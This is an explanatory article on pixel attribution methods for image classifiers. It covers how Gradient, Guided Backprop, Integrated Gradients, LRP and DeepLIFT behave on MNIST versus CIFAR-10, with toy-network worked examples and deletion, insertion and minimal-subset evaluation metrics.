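# How pixel attribution methods perform as image data grows more complex, from MNIST to CIFAR-10

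## Pixel attributions and the step from MNIST to CIFAR-10

Pixel attribution is a way of explaining what an image classifier does with a single image. A classifier, now almost always a neural network, gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as "seven", "frog" or "truck". An attribution method takes the trained classifier, the image and one of the labels, and gives each pixel a number for its contribution to the result. These numbers form an attribution map, which is usually viewed as a heatmap. Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT are among the best-known methods.

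Many of these methods do very well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and much worse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, ran nine methods on 100 images from each dataset. In one test they blurred the image, put the original pixels back in order of score, highest first, and recorded the classifier's accuracy as they did so. The insertion score is the average of that accuracy, with a maximum of 1. On MNIST, LRP and DeepLIFT both scored 0.976 and Integrated Gradients 0.973. On CIFAR-10 the same three scored 0.56, 0.57 and 0.50. The best method on CIFAR-10 was RISE, which masks random parts of the image and records how the output changes, and it scored only 0.61.

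Despite this apparent collapse, scores changed little in a second test by the same researchers. They blackened pixels in order of score and again averaged the accuracy. A low deletion score is good, because removing the important pixels should ruin the prediction. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.120 to 0.127 for LRP and DeepLIFT, and from 0.126 to 0.148 for Integrated Gradients. A general decline in the quality of the maps would not easily explain both results.

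### From pixels to a score

A greyscale image is represented by one number per pixel, its brightness, and a colour image by three, for red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies a simple function to them. In most image networks this function is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Many of the layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

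The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing the result by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The distinction matters for attribution because the probability of "cat" can fall when the logit for "dog" rises, even if the logit for "cat" stays the same. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) treats the logits as the model's output for attribution, though other researchers measure probabilities or accuracy.

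Most of the methods start from a gradient. The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel gets very slightly brighter and the others stay fixed. Suppose a toy network takes two pixels, *a* and *b*, computes 2*a* − *b*, applies a ReLU, and multiplies by 3 to get the logit. For an image with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, the sum is 1.2 and the logit is 3.6. The gradient is 6 for *a* and −3 for *b*, so brightening *a* raises the logit, and brightening *b* by the same amount lowers it half as much.

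In a second image, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9. The sum is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero and the logit is zero. Both gradients are also zero, because a tiny change to either pixel leaves the sum negative. Yet setting *b* to black raises the logit to 1.2, so *b* is clearly what holds it down. A gradient describes how the network responds to tiny changes in one image, and it can miss a pixel that matters a great deal when changed by a larger amount. Several attribution methods exist largely to address this problem.

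Gevaert and colleagues define an attribution method as a function of the model, the image and the class that returns one number for each input value. With ten classes, the method can therefore produce ten different maps of the same image, one for each class. For colour images, it returns three numbers per pixel, which researchers have to reduce to one, for example by averaging them or taking the largest absolute value.

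### The datasets

MNIST is an unusually tidy image dataset. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They shrank each digit to fit a 20×20 pixel box and placed it in a 28×28 field with its centre of mass in the middle. The background has the value 0, which software normally displays as black, and ink values go up to 255. Because each digit fits within its box, at least 384 of the 784 pixels in every image are background.

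Fashion-MNIST has the same size, format and number of classes as MNIST, but it shows clothes, shoes and bags instead of digits and is harder to classify. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, took photographs of 70,000 products from the online shop Zalando, trimmed the edges, scaled the longest side to 28 pixels, centred the item, and inverted the brightness so that the shop's pale background became dark. They left out white products, which barely stood out from the background. In their tests, a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, got 97.3% of MNIST right and 89.7% of Fashion-MNIST with the same settings.

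CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes: four kinds of vehicle and six of animal. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each image is stored as 3,072 numbers, 1,024 for each colour channel. The pictures came from web searches. The instruction sheet in Krizhevsky (2009), *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, told the people who sorted them to accept partly hidden objects, and called for unusual viewpoints and "some cluttered backgrounds". It also told them not to reject an image because its background was uniform, so the dataset has both kinds of background. The only simplification was that they had to reject pictures with two equally prominent objects.

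The Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) falls between MNIST and CIFAR-10 in complexity. It contains over 600,000 digits cropped from Google Street View images. Its Hugging Face page describes a version with 32×32 crops, each centred on one digit, many with distracting material at the sides. This version has the same ten digits as MNIST and the same image format as CIFAR-10. ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, is more complex than all three, and researchers commonly feed its images to networks at 224×224 pixels.

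| Dataset | Image size | Input values | Content | Network in the tests by Gevaert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | Centred handwritten digits on black | Two convolutional layers, one hidden layer |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | Centred clothing on a dark background | The same |
| SVHN | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | Photographed house numbers | ResNet-20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | Animals and vehicles, varied scenes | ResNet-20 |
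| ImageNet | 224×224, colour | 150,528 | Photographs of many kinds of object | ResNet-18 |

(ResNets are a family of deep networks; the number counts the layers.)

### What "complexity" covers

"Complexity" covers several different changes from MNIST to CIFAR-10, so the claim that attribution gets harder with complexity is ambiguous.

The number of inputs nearly quadruples from MNIST to CIFAR-10, but most of that increase comes from colour. The number of pixel positions rises from 784 to 1,024, less than a third more, and a test ranks only one score per position once the three colour values are combined. Bodria and colleagues attribute the falling insertion scores to larger images, in which more pixels have to be restored before accuracy recovers, but their own figures fit that explanation badly. LRP's score fell by about 0.42 from MNIST to CIFAR-10, then by another 0.28 from CIFAR-10 to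 ImageNet, where the number of pixels grows forty-nine-fold. The network also changed at that second step, so the comparison is rough, but something other than pixel count must explain a good part of the first drop.

The background seems a better candidate at first glance. On MNIST it is black and carries little information beyond the outline of the digit. In a photograph it has its own colours and textures, and a network may well use them, for example by associating sky with aeroplanes. Images within a class also vary more. A handwritten 7 has a few common forms, while a CIFAR-10 "automobile" may be a saloon or an SUV, seen from any side and sometimes half out of frame.

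People also seldom train the same network on both datasets, because a small network that is excellent on digits is mediocre on photographs. For MNIST, LeCun and colleagues list an error rate of 0.95% for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, and 12% for a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels. The early convolutional network for which Krizhevsky gives baseline results got 18% of CIFAR-10 wrong, or 11% when its training set also included altered copies of the images. Without those copies, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was higher than the linear classifier's on MNIST.

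The accuracy gap persists in recent work where networks are not heavily tuned. Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025), in *Provenance Networks*, trained networks to identify both the class of an image and the training example behind the prediction. One design classified 99.1% of MNIST images correctly and 83.2% of CIFAR-10 images; another scored 99.4% and 75.7%. Because these networks had two tasks, the figures are not a fair measure of the accuracy possible on CIFAR-10, and carefully trained deep networks do far better. But they give an idea of how much accuracy drops when a researcher moves a modest network from MNIST to CIFAR-10 without tuning it further.

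Bodria and colleagues used the same network, with two convolutional and two linear layers, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A network this small was probably much less accurate on CIFAR-10's photographs, which would affect their insertion score because it is an average of accuracy. Gevaert and colleagues trained their networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 to at least 90% accuracy and tested only on images that the network had classified correctly. To reach that accuracy on the colour datasets, they had to replace their small network with a ResNet-20. Neither study isolates the effect of the images, because accuracy probably changed between datasets in the first and network depth changed in the second.

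SVHN and CIFAR-10 offer the closest thing to a clean comparison in these experiments, because they share an image size, a network design and the 90% floor. On SVHN, DeepLIFT and two related methods beat a map of random scores on every measure that Gevaert and colleagues applied. On CIFAR-10, different methods led on different measures. This suggests that the content of the images matters even when their format stays the same, although the evidence comes from one pair of datasets and one trained network for each.

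### Why there is no answer key

All of this would be easier to sort out if researchers could compare a map with the true importance of each pixel, but nobody knows what that is. The difficulty of seeing into large networks doesn't seem to be the only reason, because the same problem arises in the toy network with two pixels, where everything about the network is known.

In the first image, where *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.4 and the logit was 3.6, the importance of pixel *a* can be measured in several ways. Its gradient is 6, and the gradient times the pixel's value is 4.8. The logit drops by 3.6 if *a* turns black and by 1.8 if it turns mid-grey (0.5), but rises by 1.2 if it turns white. Each of these is a correct answer to some question about the network, but "how much did this pixel matter?" is too vague to determine which one to use. Some of the disagreement comes from the ReLU, and real networks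 contain many ReLUs. Without the ReLU in this example, the logit would be a weighted sum, and turning *a* black would lower it by exactly 4.8, the gradient times the value.

Correlated pixels make attribution harder in photographs. Krizhevsky found that neighbouring pixels in small web images are strongly correlated, as one would expect in patches of fur or sky. When two adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information, the network may need only one of them, so it is unclear whether each should get full credit, half, or none.

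In practice the methods disagree. Bodria and colleagues found that for CIFAR-10 images of deer, some methods highlighted the top of the background and others the bottom. For an ImageNet photograph of ice hockey labelled "puck", one method highlighted the ice, two the player's stick, one the fans in the stands and one the player. Any of these could have driven the network's output, and inspecting the photograph more closely can't show which did.

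Gevaert and colleagues review several ways researchers have tried to get around this. The most obvious is to ask people whether a map makes sense. But people judge a map by where they would look themselves, so a map can look sensible and still misrepresent what the network does. A second approach is to define properties that any good method should have. One such property is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for an empty reference image. These requirements rule out some methods, but methods that satisfy the same requirements can still produce different maps.

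Researchers can also build images for which part of the correct attribution is known. In 2019, Yang and Kim pasted objects into background scenes and trained networks to recognise either the object or the scene. The experimenter then knows where the object is and whether it was relevant to the network's task. This is probably as near to ground truth as image data comes, but it doesn't determine the correct score for each pixel or show how a method performs on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

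Researchers can therefore only test the maps indirectly, by changing the image and checking whether the network's output changes as the map implies. Insertion and deletion scores are tests of this kind, as are most of the numbers researchers cite when they report that a method works on MNIST and fails on CIFAR-10. These numbers depend on both the map and the network's response to an altered image, which may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, a black patch looks like a hole in a photograph of a frog, but it blends into the background of an MNIST digit.

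## How each method turns a prediction into a pixel map

The best-known attribution methods begin with a forward pass, which computes the logit of one class from the image. They then work backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a score. They differ mainly in how they handle ReLUs and biases (the constants a layer adds to its weighted sums), and in whether they compare the image with a reference image.

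A network with two pixels and two hidden units is enough to show these differences:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
y = 2h₁ − h₂

For the example image (2, 1), the sum inside h₁ is 2 and the sum inside h₂ is 1. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the logit y is 2·2 − 1 = 3. For the reference image (0, 0), the sums are −1 and 0, so both ReLUs output zero and y is zero. Scores with the completeness property must therefore add up to 3. The network's only bias is the −1 inside h₁, and it causes much of the disagreement between the methods.

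### Gradient and gradient×input

The plain gradient needs only the network, the image and the class. The backward pass starts with a 1 at the logit and multiplies it by each weight on the way down. At a ReLU it multiplies by the slope, which is 1 if the ReLU's input was positive and 0 if it was negative. Where several routes lead to the same pixel, it adds them up. The score is

Rᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ

Pixel x₁ affects y at a rate of 2 through h₁ and −1 through h₂, for a total of 1. For x₂ the rates are 2 and 1, for a total of 3. The second rate is positive because x₂ lowers h₂ and h₂ lowers y. The map is (1, 3). Its sum, 4, has no particular meaning, since the values are rates of change, not shares of the logit. Many saliency maps also drop the sign of the gradient. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017)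 object that this hides the difference between evidence for and against a class.

Gradient×input multiplies each rate by the pixel's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes multiplying the gradient by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Ancona and colleagues explain how this differs from the plain gradient using two investments, one that returns 1.05 times the money put in and another that returns ten times. The gradient is larger for the second, which is the better place for the next dollar. But if an investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first produced $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives these contributions to the total.

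In the example, gradient×input gives (2, 3). These scores sum to 5, but the logit is 3. The difference comes from the bias, which is −1 and contributes −2 because the gradient of y with respect to it is 2. In any ReLU network, the pixel scores and bias contributions add up to the logit, but the map shows only the pixel scores. Completeness therefore fails unless the network has no biases or their contributions sum to zero.

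A pixel with the value zero always gets a score of zero, so the map depends on how the software encodes brightness. If black is 0, the whole background of an MNIST digit scores zero. Ancona and colleagues rescaled their MNIST images so that the background was −1 and the ink was 1. Zero then stands for mid-grey, so background pixels can get large scores.

### Guided Backprop

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced Guided Backprop as a way of picturing which parts of an image activate a unit deep inside a network. Two existing techniques did something similar and differed only at the ReLUs. The ordinary gradient blocks the backward signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. The "deconvnet" of Zeiler and Fergus blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative, whatever happened in the forward pass. Guided Backprop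 blocks it in both cases:

signal below the ReLU = signal above it, if that signal and the ReLU's input are both positive; otherwise 0

Guided Backprop otherwise works like the gradient method and uses no reference image. In the example, a signal of 2 arrives at h₁ and a signal of −1 at h₂. Both ReLUs had positive inputs, so the gradient method passes both signals through. Guided Backprop discards the −1, which leaves only the route through h₁ and gives the map (2, 2). The method does not satisfy completeness, and Springenberg and colleagues say that it does not compute a true gradient.

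The discarded signals come from units that lower the logit. Here, h₂ partly cancels the effect of x₁, which is why the gradient for x₁ is only 1. Guided Backprop ignores this cancellation and gives both pixels the same score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a more extreme example, a network that computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). If x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. Guided Backprop still gives x₂ a score of zero for every image, because the signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is never positive. Pixels can still get negative scores in networks whose first layer has negative weights, because no ReLU lies between those weights and the pixels.

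Guided Backprop's appeal at first was how its images looked. The deconvnet relies on a record of where the largest value was in each max-pooling region, the only value the network keeps from that region. Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without max-pooling, and for its higher layers the deconvnet gave poor images while Guided Backprop gave sharp ones. *White Box Methods* also reports that Guided Backprop's maps are somewhat sharper than the gradient's on a ResNet-34. These results don't show that the bright pixels drive the prediction, and because Guided Backprop discards negative signals, its map also depends less on which class is chosen.

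*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that the maps looked sharper on the ResNet-34 because fewer pixels had high scores.

### Integrated Gradients

As the earlier toy network showed, the gradient can miss a pixel that matters when the network's output is flat around the image. Integrated Gradients gets around this by averaging the gradient over a series of images. It needs a reference image x′ as well as the actual image x. The images in the series lie on the straight line between the two, so with a black reference they look like the same picture at increasing brightness. The method then multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the two images:

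Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at x′ + t(x − x′)

In the worked example, the image at point t is (2t, t). The sum inside h₂ is t, so h₂ is active along the whole path. The sum inside h₁ is 3t − 1, so h₁ becomes active only after the first third of the path. The gradient is (−1, 1) for that first third and (1, 3) for the rest, which averages to (1/3, 7/3). Multiplying these averages by the pixel values 2 and 1 gives scores of 2/3 and 7/3, which add up to 3.

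Completeness holds for the exact integral because adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change from one end to the other. Software has to approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the total within 5%, and advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. In the example, five evenly spaced steps are too few, giving scores of (1.2, 2.6) that add up to 3.8. With a hundred steps, the scores add up to 3.02.

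The steps also make the method slow. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) reports that with only 25 gradient evaluations per image, the method produced 5.8 maps per second on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, while LRP produced 204.

Completeness alone does not determine which map is right, because any path from the reference to the image gives a complete map. If the path raises x₁ from 0 to 2 and then x₂ from 0 to 1, the logit is still zero after the first step, so x₂ gets all the credit and the map is (0, 3). Raising x₂ first gives (3, 0). Averaging the maps over all such orders gives the Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory, which here are (1.5, 1.5).

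Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by appealing to symmetry: two pixels that play interchangeable roles in the network and have equal values should get equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. Averaging over orders also guarantees it, but uses many paths. Other researchers found counterexamples to the wider claims of uniqueness, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. They prove four new results, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method within a class of attribution methods that meets a particular set of requirements, so the support these results give the method depends on accepting those requirements.

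Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference image with a prediction score near zero and no visible content, such as a black image, though they grant that random noise also qualifies. Any pixel that matches the reference gets an attribution of zero, so a black reference gives no attribution to an object's black pixels.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the logit itself among the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) first gives the output unit a "relevance" equal to its value. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, and the total should stay the same from layer to layer. Many ways of dividing the relevance meet this condition, so LRP is a family of rules.

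The basic rule shares relevance in proportion to what each input contributed in the forward pass. If unit i has the value xᵢ and its connection to unit j has the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. Unit j adds up these contributions and its bias to get zⱼ. It then sends back

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / zⱼ

The ReLU does not alter the relevance on its way down. A problem arises when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because zⱼ is then close to zero and the shares become enormous. The ε rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

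Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε), with the sign matching that of zⱼ

In the example, with a negligible ε, the output's relevance of 3 splits into 4 for h₁ and −1 for h₂. The sum inside h₁ is 2 + 1 − 1, so its relevance of 4 splits into 4 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and −2 for the bias. The sum inside h₂ is 2 − 1, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The totals are 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, the same as for gradient×input.

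LRP does not require the user to pick a reference image, but completeness fails here because the bias has absorbed −2. Bach and colleagues mention that one can redistribute the bias's share to the inputs. Splitting it equally would give (1, 2), which adds up to 3. The stabiliser also absorbs relevance. With ε = 1 in both layers, the map becomes (1.25, 1.375), so a large ε changes the attributions as well as keeping the calculation numerically stable.

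The αβ rule keeps positive and negative contributions apart:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, zᵢⱼ⁻ is the same for negative contributions, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are their totals, including the bias. Since contributions of opposite sign no longer cancel in the denominator, the rule needs no ε to keep the shares bounded. The user chooses α and β to set how much weight negative evidence gets, and α = 1 and β = 0 give it none. In the example, h₁ then receives all the relevance (3) and splits it two to one between the pixels, so the map is (2, 1). With α = 2 and β = −1, the map is (2, 7) and the bias receives −6.

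Composite LRP uses different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a scheme for classifiers of tissue images that uses the ε rule (ε = 1) in the final fully connected layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers below. For the lower convolutional layers, Samek and colleagues recommend the γ rule, which replaces each positive weight w by (1 + γ)w before sharing out the relevance. At γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows the positive contributions dominate. They point out that this amounts to a gradient biased towards positive values, as in Guided Backprop.

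Applying the ε rule with a negligible ε to the example's top layer and the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 to its lower layer gives the map (5/3, 4/3). This composite ranks x₁ above x₂, the reverse of the ranking from the ε rule alone. A benchmark score for "LRP" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the researchers used.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*) also passes shares down through the layers, but they are shares of the change in the logit from the reference image to the actual image. It runs both images through the network, records the difference Δ at every unit, and then works backwards using "multipliers". A multiplier is like a slope, but it is measured over the whole change from the reference to the image instead of a tiny change.

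For a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule divides the change in its output by the change in its input:

m = Δoutput / Δinput

Multipliers combine like gradients: one multiplies them along each route and adds up the routes. The final score is

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · mᵢ

where mᵢ is the combined multiplier from pixel i to the logit. When the change in a ReLU's input is close to zero, Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

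In the example, the input of h₁ rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The input and output of h₂ both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Pixel x₁ has a combined multiplier of 2 · 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, and x₂ has 2 · 2/3 + 1 = 7/3. Multiplying these by the pixel values gives (2/3, 7/3), the same map as Integrated Gradients. The scores add up to 3. Completeness holds in general for ordinary image networks, but not for networks in which units multiply one another.

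Shrikumar and colleagues use a single ReLU with a bias of −10 to show another advantage of DeepLIFT over gradient×input. At an input of 9.9, the output and the gradient×input score are both zero. At 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but gradient×input assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias. With a reference input of zero, DeepLIFT assigns 0.1 to the input and nothing to the bias, so the input's score rises smoothly with the output.

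Shrikumar and colleagues also explain why it is better to apply DeepLIFT to the logit than to the probability. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂ and a function that levels off at 1 turns it into a probability, with a value of 0.5 at the reference (0, 0). If only x₁ is large, it gets the full increase of about 0.5. If both are large, the total increase is still about 0.5, so each gets only 0.25. The scores for the logit don't shrink when both inputs are large. But an input that raises every class's logit equally has no effect on the softmax probabilities, so they suggest subtracting the input's average score over all classes from its score for each class.

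The Rescale rule has a known weakness when one input limits the effect of another. If a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, both Rescale and Integrated Gradients give all the credit to the input with the value 1. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to split the credit, and their RevealCancel rule does so by treating positive and negative changes separately. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

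### When the formulas coincide

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Does completeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Gradient×input | 2 | 3 | 5 | In ReLU networks without biases |
| Guided Backprop | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |
| LRP, ε rule (tiny ε) | 2 | 3 | 5 | In ReLU networks without biases |
| LRP, αβ rule (α = 1, β = 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | Not always; biases can absorb relevance |
| LRP, composite | 5/3 | 4/3 | 3 | Not always; biases can absorb relevance |
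| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 7/3 | 3 | Yes, apart from numerical error |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2/3 | 7/3 | 3 | Yes, unless units multiply one another |

Blackening pixels does not show which of these maps is best, because setting either x₁ or x₂ alone to zero lowers the logit from 3 to 0.

The matching rows are no accident. Ancona and colleagues showed that one can compute both ε-LRP and DeepLIFT with the ordinary backward pass for gradients, after replacing the slope at each ReLU or similar function f with another number. If z is the function's input for the image and z′ its input for the reference, the replacements are

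ε-LRP: f(z) / z  
DeepLIFT: (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

Multiplying the result by the pixel value, or by its difference from the reference, gives the attribution map.

From this they derived two equivalences. The ε rule gives the same map as gradient×input if all the network's nonlinear functions are ReLUs, because f(z)/z, like the ReLU's slope, is then 1 for a positive z and 0 for a negative one. The proof assumes that the denominators include the biases and that ε is small enough to ignore. Shrikumar and colleagues had already published a version of this result in 2016.

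The ε rule gives the same map as DeepLIFT under different conditions. The reference image must be all zeros, the network must have no biases, and each nonlinear function must output zero for an input of zero. Every unit then outputs zero for the reference image, which makes the two replacement formulas identical. ReLU and tanh (an S-shaped function centred on zero) meet the last condition, but the sigmoid does not because it outputs 0.5 at zero. Its ratio f(z)/z can become huge when z is near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then failed to produce meaningful maps.

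Without the bias, the logit in the worked example becomes 5, and gradient×input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all give (2, 3). Integrated Gradients matches the others because, without biases, brightening the whole image from black never switches a ReLU on or off, so the gradient stays the same along the path. So in a ReLU network with an all-zero reference, these four methods can differ only because of the biases.

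This may explain some of the close scores on MNIST. In tests by Bodria and colleagues, LRP and DeepLIFT matched on both insertion and deletion scores for the digits, as one would expect if the biases of that small network had little effect. Shrikumar and colleagues found similar evidence when they erased pixels to turn one MNIST digit into another. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient×input, which led them to conclude that flat regions and sudden thresholds are probably not common problems on MNIST. Several methods that do well on the digits may therefore produce much the same map.

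### Why Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can part

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree in the worked example because it has only one layer of ReLUs. As the image moves in a straight line from the reference, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate, so the ReLU's average slope along this line equals its total change in output divided by its total change in input. This ratio is DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier.

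With a second layer of ReLUs this no longer has to be true. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the network from the Guided Backprop example with another that computes the same output in a different way:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))  
g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g both output 1 for the image (3, 1) and 0 for the reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same result for f, but (2, −1) for g.

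The difference comes from the outer ReLU in g. Along the path, its input starts at 0, dips to −1/3, returns to 0 at the halfway point and then climbs to 1. The ReLU is therefore inactive for the first half, which adds nothing to the pixels' Integrated Gradients attributions. DeepLIFT compares only the two ends of the path. Between them, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1, as if the ReLU had been active throughout.

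Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a defect when two networks with identical outputs get different maps. They argue that the differences could come from accidents of training rather than from the prediction. This objection is strong if the map is meant to describe how the output depends on the pixels, but weaker if it is meant to trace how a particular network computes its output, because f and g compute it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues also raise the objection against LRP, but whether it applies depends on the version. If the denominators leave out the biases, LRP gives the same two maps as DeepLIFT. If they include the biases, ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient×input and gives (3, −1) for both networks.

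In practice, Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT to be a good and much faster approximation of Integrated Gradients on most of the networks they tried, especially the simpler ones. But the two methods can diverge at more points in a deeper network. A small MNIST network has about three layers of ReLUs, while the ResNet-20 that Gevaert and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has many more, so methods that agree closely on digits may still disagree on photographs.

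### SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and RISE

Many comparisons also include SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and RISE. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added, which evens out the rapid changes in a deep network's gradient between nearby inputs. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by the gradients of the chosen class and combines them into one coarse map. RISE uses no gradients. It randomly masks many copies of the image and scores each pixel by the average output over the copies in which that pixel remains visible.

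## How agreement between prediction and explanation is scored

Prediction–explanation agreement is the degree to which an attribution map matches how the network's output responds when pixels change. Tests of it differ in which pixels they change and in whether they use the attribution scores or only their order.

A network with four pixels is enough to work through the main ones. Its output for the class of interest is

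y = 3a + 2b + c

The fourth pixel, d, has no effect. Every pixel in the image has the value 1, so the output is 6. The replacement value, which a test puts in place of a removed pixel, is 0. Removing pixel a always lowers the output by 3, b by 2 and c by 1, so the correct map is (3, 2, 1, 0).

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes pixels one by one, highest-scored first, and averages the output along the way:

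deletion = (f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(x_L)) / (L + 1)

Here f is the output, xₖ is the image without its k highest-scored pixels, and L is the total number of pixels removed. A lower mean output is better. With the correct map, the test removes pixels a, b, c and d in that order, and the outputs are 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 2. A map that ranks the pixels in reverse gives 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0, with a mean of 4.

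Gevaert and colleagues leave the intact image out of the average, which would turn these two scores into 1 and 3.5. Other researchers average the drop in output, so that higher is better, or use accuracy over many images instead of the output for a single image. These differences make it risky to compare raw scores from different studies.

Because only the order of the scores counts, the map (100, 2, 1, 0) does exactly as well as (3, 2, 1, 0), although it is badly wrong about a. The result also depends on when the test stops. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps of an MNIST zero, one from Integrated Gradients and one from Occlusion-1, which blanks out one pixel at a time and records the change in output. Removing the pixels that Occlusion-1 ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but Integrated Gradients was ahead after about 20 removals. Gevaert and colleagues stop after removing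 15% of the pixels, because the image looks less like a real one as more are removed.

Deletion also favors some kinds of map over others. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on linear models, for which the gradient exactly describes how the output responds to each input. The gradient scored about as well as random numbers. Integrated Gradients, which takes the pixel's value into account, did much better.

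Insertion runs the other way, restoring pixels to an empty image made entirely of replacement values:

insertion = (f(z₀) + f(z₁) + … + f(z_L)) / (L + 1)

where zₖ is the empty image with the k highest-scored pixels restored. The correct map gives 0, 3, 5, 6 and 6, with a mean of 4, and higher is better. These are the outputs from the bad deletion run in reverse order. If both tests use the same replacement value and run through every pixel, inserting the best pixels first produces the same images as deleting the worst pixels first. Full insertion therefore tests whether the network can do without the pixels at the bottom of the map.

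Both tests have several names and inventors. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that researchers often credit them to the 2018 RISE paper, although Wojciech Samek and others proposed a similar test in 2015.

### Minimal subset

Deletion and insertion, at least when they use logits, follow a single class. But whether the network still predicts that class depends on the other logits as well. Gevaert and colleagues therefore propose counting how many pixels it takes to change the prediction:

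minimal subset deletion = the smallest k for which xₖ gets a different label from x

minimal subset insertion = the smallest k for which zₖ gets the same label as x

Suppose the four-pixel network has a second class whose logit is always 2. With the correct map, deletion lowers the first class's logit from 6 to 3 and then to 1, so the label changes after two pixels. With the reverse map, the label changes only after all four are deleted. Insertion restores the original label after one pixel with the correct map and after three with the reverse map. For both deletion and insertion, a lower pixel count is better.

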